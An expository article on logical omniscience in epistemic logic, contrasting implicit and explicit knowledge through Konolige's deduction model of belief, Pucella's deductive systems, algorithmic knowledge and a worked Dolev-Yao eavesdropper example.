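# Deductive systems as models of feasible explicit knowledge: Horn theories and polynomial-time inference

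## Knowing what follows and being able to work it out

A deductive system is a set of rules, each of which lets a reasoner infer one fact from finitely many others in a single step. Logicians and computer scientists use such systems to model explicit knowledge, meaning what an agent (a person, a program, a processor in a network) can derive from its observations with its own rules. The usual alternative is to assume that the agent knows everything that follows logically from its information, however long it would take to work out. If a fast procedure can determine whether a given fact is derivable with the rules, the deductive model describes knowledge that the agent could compute and use. "Fast" normally means in polynomial time, a standard from complexity theory. The best-known rule sets that meet this standard are Horn theories, whose rules have the form "if p1 and ... and pn, then q".

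The model addresses a problem in epistemic logic, the branch of logic concerned with knowledge and belief. Georg Henrik von Wright began the modern formal study of the field in 1951. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) supplied the interpretation on which most later work rests. The problem arises from that interpretation.

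### Truth in every situation the agent cannot rule out

Hintikka described knowledge in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. An agent's information rules out some worlds, and the agent knows a statement φ if φ is true in all the others. Logicians write Kφ for "the agent knows φ". More exactly, Kφ is true in a world w if and only if φ is true in every world that the agent cannot tell apart from w.

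The encyclopedia illustrates this with Zoe, who wants to feed the hens in a yard, but only if there is no dog there. There are four possible situations, depending on whether there is a hen and whether there is a dog. Zoe has sharp ears but cannot see the yard, where a hen would cluck all the time and a dog would never bark. Suppose there is a hen and no dog. The clucking rules out the two situations without a hen. Both remaining situations include a hen but only one includes a dog, so Zoe knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

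So far the account gives sensible answers. The more situations a person can't rule out, the less they know, and they learn by ruling some out. The problems begin with the other things Zoe knows.

Suppose she knows φ and also knows that if φ then ψ. In every situation she cannot rule out, both of these are true, so ψ is true there as well. By the definition, she knows ψ. Her knowledge is closed under implication:

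(Kφ ∧ K(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Kψ

A tautology is a statement that is true whatever the facts are, such as "there is a dog or there is no dog". It is therefore true in every situation Zoe cannot rule out, so she knows it. The same holds for every other tautology, including those that fill a thousand pages. If ψ follows logically from φ, then "if φ then ψ" is a tautology, so Zoe knows it. If she also knows φ, then she knows ψ, because her knowledge is closed under implication. An agent that knows all tautologies and all the logical consequences of what it knows is called logically omniscient.

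Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) conclude in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, a standard textbook, that omniscience seems unavoidable as long as knowledge means truth in all possible worlds. Any remedy has to drop that definition, change what counts as truth or as a world, or add a further condition that an agent must meet to know something.

Hintikka recognized that his logic did not match the ordinary verb "to know", since a person who knows p may fail to see that q follows, particularly if the statements are complicated. He first responded by changing the vocabulary. He called it "indefensible" to know the axioms of a theory and deny one of its remote theorems, meaning that a patient enough argument could persuade the person to give up the denial, not that the person was irrational or dishonest. Critics objected that the word faults a proposition for a limit of the thinker. They seem to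 have won the argument, since few philosophers adopted the new vocabulary.

### The chess player and the eavesdropper

A person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, even though the rules determine the answer. Chess is a finite game, so in principle one could work backwards from the final positions to the opening. *Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper from the research institute SRI, describes two computer agents who are about to play chess. One establishes that the other knows the rules, then argues that its opponent must know whether White has a forced win. The opponent reflects and agrees, and they decide that there is no reason to play. No foreseeable computer could search the whole game, so each has drawn a false conclusion about what the other knows and even about what it knows itself. They make this mistake because, in their model of belief, an agent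 believes every consequence of its beliefs.

In the second example, multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 takes a moment, but recovering the two primes from 8,051 requires a slow search. If the primes are large enough, no known method can finish on today's computers in any useful time. Some forms of public-key cryptography depend on this difference in difficulty. Anyone can use the published product to encrypt a message, but reading the message is easy only for someone who has the two factors.

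On the possible-worlds account, an eavesdropper who has the product and an encrypted message also knows the product's two factors, because arithmetic does not vary and the product has the same factors in every situation she cannot rule out. She therefore knows the content of the message too. An analyst who had only this notion of knowledge could not distinguish her from the intended recipient, and so could not state what the encryption achieves. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give the adversary who cannot factor a large number as one of the cases in which omniscience becomes a real obstacle and not just an idealisation.

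People also fall short of omniscience when they reason badly, refuse to accept what follows from their own views, or lack a concept. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo 2026) adapts Robert Stalnaker's example of William III of England, who could know that England could avoid war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. "England can avoid war with France" is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war with France, and England either can or cannot avoid nuclear war with France", yet it would be odd to say he grasped the longer sentence. More time to calculate would not have helped William, but it would help the chess player and the eavesdropper, and a computational model of knowledge can describe their kind of limit.

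### Implicit and explicit knowledge

One way out is to accept that the possible-worlds definition captures only part of what people mean by knowledge. *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) gave an early formal statement of this position. Implicit belief covers everything that follows from what an agent believes, so it is logically omniscient by design. Explicit belief covers what the agent actually holds and needs its own logic, which Levesque also wanted to be easier to compute with. The same division applies to knowledge. Implicit knowledge, written K, is what is true in every situation compatible with the agent's information, whether or not the agent could work it out. Explicit knowledge, written X, is what the agent can work out; in the deductive model, this is what it can derive from its observations with its own rules. The eavesdropper has implicit but not explicit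 knowledge of the factors.

Implicit knowledge is what a designer or analyst ascribes to the parts of a system from outside. If a processor in a network has received certain messages, the designer can prove that some fact holds in every state of the network compatible with them, and can use that fact in specifying how the processor should behave. The processor isn't assumed to compute any of this, so omniscience does no harm. Explicit knowledge matters when we ask what an agent will be able to do. Fagin and colleagues give the example of a knowledge base, a store of statements that answers queries. It should answer "yes" if it knows φ, "no" if it knows that φ is false, and "I don't know" otherwise. With K in place of "knows", this specifies the right answers, but to give them the knowledge base needs a way to compute which case it is in.

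Many statements of interest involve both implicit and explicit knowledge. Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* considers the requirement that one party in a security protocol should know that an adversary cannot compute the secret being exchanged. The party's knowledge is implicit, and it is up to the analyst to prove it, while the adversary lacks explicit knowledge of the secret.

It is less clear how to define explicit knowledge. In a well-known proposal by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, an agent explicitly knows φ if it is aware of φ and implicitly knows it, meaning that φ is true in every situation the agent cannot rule out. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) objects that if an agent implicitly knows φ and implicitly knows that φ implies ψ, then awareness of ψ is enough to make ψ explicit knowledge, even if the agent has never drawn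 that inference. Suppose White can force a win at chess. Under this definition, anyone who knew the rules and had the sentence "White can force a win" in mind would explicitly know that it is true, without having analysed a single position.

The objection has force if awareness means having a statement in mind. In a later chapter, Fagin and colleagues instead stipulate that an agent is aware of φ only if its own algorithm returns a definite answer about φ. If the algorithm makes no mistakes, combining implicit knowledge with awareness then gives the right result, but only because the algorithm has already worked out the answer. That is a reason to describe the agent's reasoning directly, as Pucella does with deduction rules.

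### Entailment, and how hard it is to decide

Agents with limited computing power can sometimes come close to omniscience. Fagin and colleagues describe Alice, whose information leaves exactly three situations open. Even with modest powers, she may be able to check a given statement in all three, since the work grows only in proportion to the length of the statement and the size of the description of the situations. In that sense she can know every tautology, though she does not know which of the things she knows are tautologies. Her task is easy because she starts with a short list of situations. Most agents have a list of statements instead, and even a short one can leave an enormous number of situations open.

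This example uses three atoms, which are statements with no logical parts: h, "there is a hen in the yard"; d, "there is a dog in the yard"; and g, "the gate is open". A clause is a disjunction, an "or", of atoms and negated atoms. Suppose Zoe hears rustling and concludes "h or d". She also knows that a dog can get in only through the gate, so "not d, or g" is true. These two clauses are her theory. A model of a theory is an assignment of true or false to the atoms that makes every statement in the theory true. With three atoms, there are eight assignments to check.

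| h | d | g | h or d | not d, or g | Model of the theory? | h or g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | yes | true |
| true | true | false | true | false | no | true |
| true | false | true | true | true | yes | true |
| true | false | false | true | true | yes | true |
| false | true | true | true | true | yes | true |
| false | true | false | true | false | no | false |
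| false | false | true | false | true | no | true |
| false | false | false | false | true | no | false |

A theory entails a statement if the statement is true in every model of the theory. Zoe's theory has four models, and "h or g" is true in all of them, so the theory entails it. The theory does not entail g, because one model has a hen, no dog and a closed gate. If the two clauses are all the information Zoe has, their models are exactly the situations she cannot rule out. Her theory then entails exactly what she implicitly knows, so turning K into answers takes the same computation as deciding entailment.

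Filling in the table is impractical when there are many atoms, because each new atom doubles the number of rows. With 30 atoms there are about a billion rows, and with 300 the number of rows has 91 digits. Complexity theorists contrast this exponential growth with polynomial time, in which a fixed power of the input size bounds an algorithm's running time. For an input of size n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. The literature on feasible knowledge mostly uses polynomial time as the limit on what real agents can work out, though whether this is the right limit is open to dispute.

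The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is such a question, because one division by 83 confirms the answer. Satisfiability, which asks whether a set of clauses has a model, is also in NP, since any model serves as the proof. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has a short proof of this kind, and entailment is one of them. For example, the row with a hen, no dog and a closed gate is enough to show that Zoe's theory does not entail g.

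A problem is coNP-complete if it is in coNP and every other problem in coNP can be translated into it in polynomial time, which makes it as hard as any problem in the class. Recognising the tautologies of propositional logic, the logic of atoms joined by "and", "or" and "not", is coNP-complete, as Halpern and Pucella note. A tautology is a statement that the empty theory entails, so deciding entailment in propositional logic is coNP-complete too. A polynomial-time algorithm for entailment would yield one for every problem in coNP and, with the answers swapped, for every problem in NP. P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, would then equal NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm or shown that there is none.

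Researchers often assumed something stronger, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) summarises as the claim that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. The hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method, found by an AI model and formalised in the proof checker Lean, for satisfiability with at most three atoms or negated atoms per clause. Its running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than the number of variables, which is less than exponential but not polynomial. OpenAI announced another refutation in the same week. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that OpenAI's algorithm does better than trying every assignment only on inputs with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which are too large for any computer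 to store. Entailment therefore need not take exponential time, but the new results don't help a working agent, and entailment still has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP.

Completeness describes the worst case over all theories, so an agent whose clauses have a convenient form may do much better. The existence of a fast algorithm also doesn't guarantee that an agent can work out the answer. Whether White can force a win in chess is a single question with a fixed answer, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly and instantly. A chess player could run both and still not know the answer, because she cannot tell which program is right. For this reason, Fagin and colleagues make the agent's algorithm part of its state, alongside its data.

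## Deduction rules as a description of what an agent can infer

If an agent's algorithm is part of its state, we can say that the agent explicitly knows a fact when the algorithm confirms it. But the algorithm may be any procedure, so very little holds for all such agents. Pucella narrows the idea to agents whose algorithm uses a fixed set of rules to look for a derivation of the fact. An analyst can then work out from the rules what the agent can and cannot infer.

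### Terms, rules and derivations

Facts are written as terms in a simple formal language. The language has finitely many operation symbols, each with a fixed number of arguments. Those with no arguments are constants, such as m for a particular message or k1 for a particular key. The language also has variables, which stand for unspecified terms. Constants and variables are terms, and applying an operation symbol to the right number of terms gives another term. For example, if encr is a two-argument symbol for encryption, then encr(m, k1) and encr(encr(m, k1), k1) are terms. A ground term is a term without variables.

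A deductive system D is a set of rules, each of which pairs a finite set of terms with a single term. A rule has the form

t1, ..., tn ▷ t

and means that an agent who has t1 to tn may infer t immediately. The symbol ▷ can be read as "therefore". The set of premises may be empty, in which case the agent can infer t from nothing. Most rules contain variables, so that one rule covers many cases. A ground substitution picks out one of the cases by replacing each variable, wherever it occurs, with a ground term.

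Let Γ be the set of terms from which the agent starts. A derivation of t from Γ is a finite sequence of ground terms ending in t. Each term in the sequence must be obtained by substituting ground terms for any variables in either a member of Γ or a conclusion of a rule. In the second case, the rule's premises, under the same substitution, must all appear earlier in the sequence. If such a derivation exists, t is derivable from Γ, and we write Γ ⊢_D t.

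Deductive systems are therefore monotonic, meaning that if Γ ⊢_D t and Γ′ contains everything in Γ, then Γ′ ⊢_D t. Any derivation of t from Γ is also a derivation from Γ′, so new premises never remove a conclusion. Derivability depends only on the form of the terms, not on whether they are true, so a badly chosen set of rules can fail to derive obvious truths or can derive falsehoods from truths.

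### What an eavesdropper can read

In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described the attacker that security researchers now usually assume when they analyse a protocol. She can take messages apart, and she can decrypt them if she has the right key, but she has no other way to break a cipher. Pucella writes her abilities as a deductive system. The term recv(x) means that she has received x, and has(x) means that she can extract x from what she has received. Encrypting x under the key y gives encr(x, y), and joining x and y end to end gives conc(x, y). The inverse of y, which undoes encryption under y, is inv(y). Four rules cover reading:

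| Name | Rule | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | recv(x) ▷ has(x) | She has whatever she has received. |
| Decrypt | has(inv(y)), has(encr(x, y)) ▷ has(x) | An encrypted message and the inverse key give her the message. |
| First part | has(conc(x, y)) ▷ has(x) | She can take the first half of a joined message. |
| Second part | has(conc(x, y)) ▷ has(y) | She can take the second half. |

Suppose she intercepts the message m encrypted under k1, the inverse of k1 encrypted under k2, and the unencrypted inverse of k2. She can then read m.

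| Step | Term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | recv(encr(m, k1)) | intercepted |
| 2 | recv(encr(inv(k1), k2)) | intercepted |
| 3 | recv(inv(k2)) | intercepted |
| 4 | has(encr(m, k1)) | Receive, from step 1 |
| 5 | has(encr(inv(k1), k2)) | Receive, from step 2 |
| 6 | has(inv(k2)) | Receive, from step 3 |
| 7 | has(inv(k1)) | Decrypt, from steps 5 and 6, with x = inv(k1) and y = k2 |
| 8 | has(m) | Decrypt, from steps 4 and 7, with x = m and y = k1 |

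If we remove the third item, inv(k2), the Receive rule still gives her has(encr(m, k1)) and has(encr(inv(k1), k2)). To open the first message she needs inv(k1), which is encrypted in the second, and to open the second she needs inv(k2), which she no longer has. Neither message is a joined one, so the splitting rules do not apply. No rule adds to the two terms she started with and the two she inferred, so every derivation from the two intercepted messages consists of these four terms. They do not include has(m), so she can't get the secret, even though the first message contains it.

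One sequence is enough to show that a fact is derivable, but showing that it isn't takes an argument about every possible sequence. Here the argument was short because the rules soon stopped producing new conclusions, which doesn't always happen. Pucella also gives the eavesdropper rules for composing messages. She can construct anything she has, and she can join any two things she can construct or encrypt one under the other. If she has received encr(m, k1), inv(k1) and k2, for example, she can construct encr(m, k2), and so pass the secret on under a different key. But she can also construct m followed by m, then m followed by that, and so on without end, so listing everything derivable can no longer show that something is not derivable. Whether another method works, and how quickly, depends on the rules.

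Leaving a rule off the list assumes that the attacker cannot make that inference. For example, no rule derives x from encr(x, y) alone, so proving that has(m) is underivable shows only that m is secret from an attacker who cannot break the cipher. Modeling an eavesdropper who can factor large numbers quickly would require another rule.

### Konolige's deduction model of belief

Pucella acknowledges that this way of modelling explicit knowledge is essentially that of Kurt Konolige, a computer scientist at SRI. Konolige published an early paper on it, *A Deductive Model of Belief* (1983), and worked it out in detail in a Stanford thesis, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (1984), which was followed by a book in 1986. *Belief and Incompleteness*, the paper with the two chess-playing agents, is a shorter account drawn from the thesis. Moore, Croft and colleagues reprint it in full in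 *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (1985).

Konolige started from the robot-planning programs of the time. One part of such a program typically stored sentences about the world, and other parts sent it queries. On receiving a query, it applied inference rules to the stored sentences and tried to derive the sentence in question. A control strategy decided which rules to apply and when to give up. The formal model keeps the sentences and the rules and leaves out the control strategy. It is a pair (B, R), where B is a set of sentences, the base beliefs, and R is a set of deduction rules. The agent believes everything derivable from B with R:

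bel(B, R) = { p : B ⊢_R p }

Konolige requires each rule to be computable, to have a fixed, finite number of premises and to be sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. One might drop the soundness requirement to model, for instance, people's reasoning with syllogisms, which often goes wrong. The rules need not be complete, so B may entail sentences that the agent cannot derive.

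This is how the model avoids omniscience. Zoe, outside the hen yard, had two clauses, "h or d" (there is a hen or a dog) and "not d, or g" (there is no dog, or the gate is open). Together they entail "h or g". Suppose her only rule is

x, (not x, or y) ▷ y

If someone tells her that there is a dog, she has d and can infer g. Otherwise she cannot apply the rule, since neither clause gives her d by itself, and she never reaches "h or g". Her beliefs are closed under her own rule but not under logical consequence, and more time would not help her. Konolige compares such an agent to a pupil who cannot solve x + a = b for x because he doesn't know that he may subtract the same quantity from both sides.

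Agents also have to reason about the gaps in each other's rules, as Konolige shows by changing an old puzzle. A king paints a white dot on the forehead of each of three advisers. He tells them that at least one dot is white and asks each in turn for the colour of his own. In the usual version, the first two do not know, and the third works out that his dot is white. If it were black, the second adviser would have known that his own was white, because the first would have known his colour if he had seen two black dots. In Konolige's version, the third adviser says that he doesn't know either, but that he would if the second were wiser. He suspects that the second lacks the rules needed to draw a conclusion from the first one's reply, in which case he can't infer his own colour from the second's "I don't know". A model in which everyone believes all the consequences of their beliefs cannot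 represent this suspicion. In the deduction model, the third adviser can attribute to the second a weaker set of rules than his own. A tutoring program could represent a beginner in the same way, adding rules as the beginner learned.

Konolige assumes a set of base beliefs. Pucella finds this incomplete because it leaves open which facts an agent starts with in each state, and proposes that they are the agent's observations. For the eavesdropper, an observation is a record that she has received a particular message, and an extra rule, ob(recv(x)) ▷ recv(x), makes these records available to the other rules. Observations can be wrong unless the modeller excludes such cases. For example, an agent can observe that Alice is holding an apple when she isn't. General knowledge, such as the rules of chess, needs another source. The modeller can store it in the agent's state or encode it in the deduction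 rules, if necessary as rules without premises.

### Closure under the agent's own rules

An agent in the deduction model believes everything its rules could derive, however long the derivation. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, object that Konolige assumes this closure while "ignoring the effort involved in performing the deductions". Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, say that several other proposals, including Levesque's logic of explicit belief, turn believers into perfect reasoners in a weak logic. That description also fits the deduction model. If the rules are complete, the logic is no longer weak, and Konolige proved that the model then reduces to a possible-worlds logic.

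The chess player needs only trivial inferences to work out whether White can force a win, such as that a move is legal or that a position is checkmate. If her rules cover these steps, a derivation of the answer exists, so by the definition of bel(B, R) she already believes it, which is the mistaken conclusion Konolige set out to avoid.

Konolige deals with this by choosing different rules. Each position has a value for the player: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If it is her move, she takes the highest value among the possible next positions. If it is her opponent's move, she takes the lowest. She knows the value of a finished game and may estimate the value of any other position. A marker records whether a value rests on a complete search or on estimates. If her rules work only down to a certain depth, she can reach an estimate for the opening position but never a value marked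 as resting on a complete search. The rules can be applied without limit because the depth limit is built into them.

The method works for a reasoner that follows every line of thought to a fixed depth. It works less well for one that must divide a limited time, say a minute, among all its lines of thought, because the time it spends on some limits how far it can follow the others. Konolige accepts that the deduction model only approximates such a reasoner.

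If a model drops closure altogether, an agent's beliefs become hard to predict. Suppose an agent believes only its base beliefs and what it can derive from them in a single step, and its base beliefs are p, "if p then q" and "if q then r". It believes q but not r, even though r follows in one step from q and "if q then r". An observer who knew only that the agent believed q and "if q then r" could not tell whether it believed r, because that depends on whether q was a base belief. To predict the agent's beliefs, the observer would need an account of its unfinished proofs and the order in which it works on them. Konolige assumes closure mainly to avoid this.

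He also suggests attaching to each belief a count of the inferences behind it, and blocking any inference that would take the count above a limit. Kaplan and Schubert reply that the number then becomes part of what the agent believes, where it has no ordinary meaning. An agent could even believe a number attached to no statement. This objection seems right, but it applies to putting the count into the agent's language, not to counting inferences.

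Another reply accepts closure and reads "explicitly knows" as "can derive on demand". On this reading, bel(B, R) is the set of queries to which the agent could find the answer "yes", rather than a list of sentences in its memory, so it is not odd for the set to be infinite. Security analysts need this notion because an eavesdropper who could decrypt a message but hasn't yet done so is already a threat. However, if the shortest derivation takes a billion years, the agent cannot produce it on demand in any useful sense. The reading therefore suits rule sets for which a fast procedure decides what is derivable, but the original problem remains for other rule sets.

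Kaplan and Schubert use a stricter standard, on which a person believes only what she can see to be true "with no conscious effort", given what she has learned. Most people who can say whether 12 is prime will also say that they have known the answer for a long time. Asked about 97, they have to think, and then they say that they worked it out and know it now. On the "can derive" reading they knew it all along, which is not how most people use the word "know". But it is also reasonable to ask what an agent can derive, and the deductive model addresses that question.

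### Modelling the mechanism itself

Kaplan and Schubert replace the set of rules with a belief machine, which consists of two computable functions, ASK and TELL. Both take a state of the machine and a sentence. ASK returns yes or no, and TELL returns a new state, in which the machine may or may not have accepted the sentence. An agent believes φ if ASK answers yes to φ in the machine's current state. The machine may store what it learns in any form, such as sentences or maps, but it must answer every query in finite time. Slower, deliberate reasoning takes place outside the machine. If that reasoning produces a new conclusion, the agent TELLs it to the machine, which changes the agent's beliefs.

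The two authors designed the machine to study how one agent can predict another's beliefs by simulation. An observer who knows that Mary sees dark clouds and hears thunder may ask what she herself would conclude, and decide that Mary expects rain. In the model, the observer takes a machine in its initial state, TELLs it the things Mary is known to believe, and ASKs it about rain. Assuming that all agents have the same kind of machine, Kaplan and Schubert prove that the method gives only correct conclusions if the machine meets three conditions:

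- Telling the machine something it already believes leaves its set of beliefs unchanged.
- A finite list of sentences, told to a machine in its initial state, can reproduce any set of beliefs the machine can have.
- If the machine can accept a list of sentences without giving anything up, the order of the list makes no difference.

The first condition is closure again. The agent that stopped after one inference would fail it, because being told q, which it already believed, would lead it to infer r. So closure is not specific to deduction rules. Without it, an observer who knows some of an agent's beliefs may be unable to predict the rest. Kaplan and Schubert, however, apply closure only to the inferences an agent makes automatically.

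Kaplan and Schubert note that an agent in Konolige's model can have beliefs that no program could compute, for example if its rules are complete for first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". They don't count this as an advantage, since no such agent could exist. In their own model, a belief machine that believes P may give it up when told "not P", while an agent in Konolige's model adds "not P" to its base and believes both.

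The models are much closer, though still not equivalent, when only machines that never reject or retract anything are considered. Kaplan and Schubert construct a machine that no finite set of Konolige's rules can match. It pairs sentences with computer programs and has a numbered list of tautologies. When told a sentence, it answers yes to tautology number j if the program paired with that sentence stops within j steps. It can always answer, because it only has to run the program for j steps. If the program never stops, the machine believes only the sentence it was told, and if the program stops, it believes infinitely many. If a finite set of rules gave the same beliefs, one could list all the programs that never stop by applying the rules to each sentence until nothing new appeared. No procedure can list those programs, so no such set of rules exists.

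The result requires the number of rules to be finite. Kaplan and Schubert show that if infinitely many rules are allowed, a set of rules can match any machine that satisfies the first and third conditions and never rejects a sentence. The set contains one rule for each finite set of inputs and each conclusion the machine draws from it. Pucella's definition doesn't limit the number of rules, so this set counts as a deductive system there. It would be useless as a description, though, because one would have to run the machine to find out the rules.

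Which model is better depends on what one knows about the agent. Most reasoning programs have a control strategy that stops before the rules have been applied exhaustively. A deduction structure may not match such a program at all, and if one does, its rules will differ from the program's own. A belief machine describes the program more directly. But a belief machine in general is only a pair of functions, so knowing that an agent has one reveals little about the agent. The proof that the eavesdropper cannot read m took a few lines because her four rules were stated explicitly.

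### Conclusions that take time

A state in Pucella's model describes an agent at a single moment. The model does not cover how the agent came to make its observations or what it will do next. A modeller can describe a forgetful agent by giving it fewer observations in one state than in another, but nothing in the model connects the two states. Because derivability is monotonic, an agent that gains observations keeps all its explicit knowledge. The model therefore cannot describe someone who infers that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, then withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Konolige deliberately excludes this kind of reasoning to concentrate on straightforward deduction.

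Even if an agent never forgets or retracts a belief, the time its reasoning takes can matter. In *Step-Logics*, Drapkin and Perlis imagine two agents who must find out whether C is true, and who are both able to derive it. Each works out that the other can derive C, assumes that the other has done so, and stops. A model that treats being able to derive C as believing it would make both assumptions true, even though neither agent has derived C. Drapkin and Perlis also mention Nell, who is in the path of a train. Her rescuer has to notice that time is passing while he plans, and he may even take too long to work out that his plan will take too long.

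In Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis's step-logic, inference takes time. An agent that has p, "if p then q" and "if q then r" at step 1 has q at step 2 and r at step 3. At every step i it also has the belief Now(i), which it drops at the next step because it is no longer true. Most other beliefs carry over. If the agent has both φ and "not φ" at some step, it registers the contradiction at the next step and then stops carrying either of them forward, though it may derive one of them again from something else. The agent can also notice what it did not know at the previous step. In one of their examples, a person believes that if he had a brother he would know it. He finds no belief that he has a brother, and a step later concludes that he has none. The reasoning is nonmonotonic, since the agent can lose conclusions as it goes on.

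Modelling inference step by step is closer to how a person or a program reasons, but it makes the analyst's work harder. What the agent believes at step 50 depends on the order in which it learned and inferred things, and there may be no final set of conclusions to study. The amount of computation can also grow quickly. In the simplest version, the agent received more and more tautologies to reason from, and the theorems soon became so numerous that an IBM PC-AT struggled to compute them. A model of Nell's rescuer has to account for the time that reasoning takes. The designer of a security protocol, however, usually has to assume that the eavesdropper can take as long as she likes, so the set of everything her rules can derive is more useful.

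## A logic that contains both implicit and explicit knowledge

A protocol designer needs a logic with operators for both implicit knowledge (K) and explicit knowledge (X) to state that Alice implicitly knows that an eavesdropper does not explicitly know a secret. Konolige's model covers only what agents can derive. Pucella combines deduction rules with Hintikka's possible situations and builds on an earlier, more general account of explicit knowledge.

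### Why algorithms in general obey no laws

*Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) defines explicit knowledge in terms of algorithms. In its model, an agent's state consists of data and an algorithm. Given the data and a statement φ, the algorithm always stops and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent explicitly knows φ, written Xφ, if and only if the algorithm returns "Yes". "No" means the agent does not know φ, not that φ is false, and "?" means the algorithm could not determine whether the agent knows φ.

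Agents can differ in their data, their algorithms or both. A blackjack player who counts cards has more data than a novice who looks only at the cards on the table, and also a better algorithm for deciding whether to draw. The definition also fits how programmers use the word "know". A programmer may write that A should stop sending a message to B once A knows that B has received it. This usually means that A should wait for an acknowledgement from B, which A can check for, even though A could sometimes infer receipt sooner, for instance from a message that a third party could not have sent unless B had already received A's.

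This definition is so general that it yields almost no logical laws. One algorithm may return "Yes" for p and for "if p then q" but "?" for q. Another may return "Yes" for "p and q" and "No" for "q and p", or "Yes" for both p and "not p". A programmer can write an algorithm that breaks any proposed law connecting an agent's explicit knowledge of some statements with its explicit knowledge of others. The remaining laws are those of propositional logic, with each formula Xφ treated as an additional atom, and a link to implicit knowledge. The algorithm and its data are both part of the agent's state, so the output is the same in all situations the agent cannot tell apart. The agent therefore implicitly knows whether it explicitly knows φ.

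Halpern and colleagues get more laws by restricting the algorithms. They call an algorithm sound if it returns "Yes" only when Kφ is true and "No" only when Kφ is false. For an agent with a sound algorithm, Xφ implies Kφ, and hence φ. Soundness is a weak condition, since an algorithm that always returns "?" is sound. If a sound algorithm never returns "?", X coincides with K and the agent is logically omniscient again.

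Some useful algorithms are not sound. In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern and Pucella (2005) extend the definition to algorithms that toss coins, for example to model an eavesdropper who guesses keys at random. They treat a "Yes" from such an algorithm as evidence for φ, but a "Yes" need not make φ probable, even if the algorithm rarely errs. Suppose one key in a million is right, and a test always accepts the right key but also accepts one wrong key in a thousand. Out of a million keys, it accepts the right one and about a thousand wrong ones, so a key that passes is almost certainly wrong.

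Konolige's agents are a special case of the 1994 model, provided that they have finitely many base beliefs and some procedure decides what the rules can derive. The algorithm then searches for a derivation, as it does for the agents in Pucella's logic. Step-logic is another special case, in which the data are the statements deduced so far and the algorithm only checks whether φ is among them.

### States, observations and the two operators

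Pucella describes a situation as a pair (e, O). O is the finite set of the agent's observations, and e is everything else about the situation. Observations are basic facts, which the logic represents as ground terms such as recv(m). A structure consists of a set of such states, an interpretation that makes each basic fact true or false in each state, and a deductive system D for the agent. The agent cannot tell two states apart if and only if it has the same observations in both. The language has "not", "and" and three further operators:

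| Formula | Reading | Condition for truth in the state (e, O) |
|---|---|---|
| Ob(p) | the agent observes p | p is in O |
| Kφ | the agent implicitly knows φ | φ is true in every state of the structure whose observations are exactly O |
| Xφ | the agent explicitly knows φ | the rules of D derive φ from the terms ob(p), one for each p in O |

To evaluate Kφ, one checks whether φ is true in the other states where the agent has the same observations. Xφ depends only on the rules and the observations, regardless of whether φ is true in any state.

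Since the rules apply to terms, every formula needs a corresponding term. Pucella adds a symbol for each operator, so "not has(m)" becomes not(has(m)), and Xφ becomes xknow applied to the term for φ. An agent can then reason about its own explicit knowledge. If it has the rule x ▷ xknow(x), then whenever it explicitly knows φ, it also explicitly knows that it does. A modeller can restrict the rule to some terms or leave it out.

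Pucella's language has no symbol for "or", and "h or d" is shorthand for "not (not h and not d)". Because these are the same formula, they have the same translation, and an agent that explicitly knows one explicitly knows the other. This small degree of omniscience comes from the notation. To model an agent that overlooks the equivalence, one has to add "or" as a separate symbol with its own rules.

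### The eavesdropper in two states

With her four reading rules and the observation rule, the eavesdropper from the Dolev-Yao example can derive has(x) only if she can extract x. But Pucella counts has(x) as true in every state where the eavesdropper has intercepted a message that contains x, even if she cannot extract x. A message contains itself. A joined message also contains whatever either half contains, and an encrypted message contains whatever the original message contains, but not the key.

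Consider a structure with two states that differ in what she has intercepted.

| | State s1 | State s2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted messages | encr(m, k1) and encr(inv(k1), k2) | the same two, and inv(k2) |
| has(m) | true | true |
| K has(m) | true | true |
| X has(m) | false | true |

In both states, has(m) is true because encr(m, k1) contains m. Its truth depends only on her observations, so it is also true in every state she cannot tell apart from the actual one, and she implicitly knows it. Her rules derive has(m) in s2, as shown earlier, but not in s1, because there she lacks the inverse of k2.

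In s1, has(m) is true in the sense that someone carrying a locked box with a letter inside has the letter. K has(m) is true because her observations establish that she has m in this sense, even though she can't read it. X has(m) is false because her rules don't let her extract m. She explicitly knows that she has observed recv(encr(m, k1)), a term in which m occurs, but she can't take that term apart without inv(k1). If the modeller instead counted has(m) as true only when she could extract m, both has(m) and K has(m) would be false in s1.

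Explicit knowledge can also be false. An agent that has the rule ob(x) ▷ x and makes a false observation explicitly knows a falsehood. This cannot happen if all observations are true and no rule leads from true premises to a false conclusion in any state. Every line of a derivation is then true, including the last, so Xφ implies φ. The agent can give the same derivation in every state with the same observations, so φ is true in all of them and Xφ also implies Kφ.

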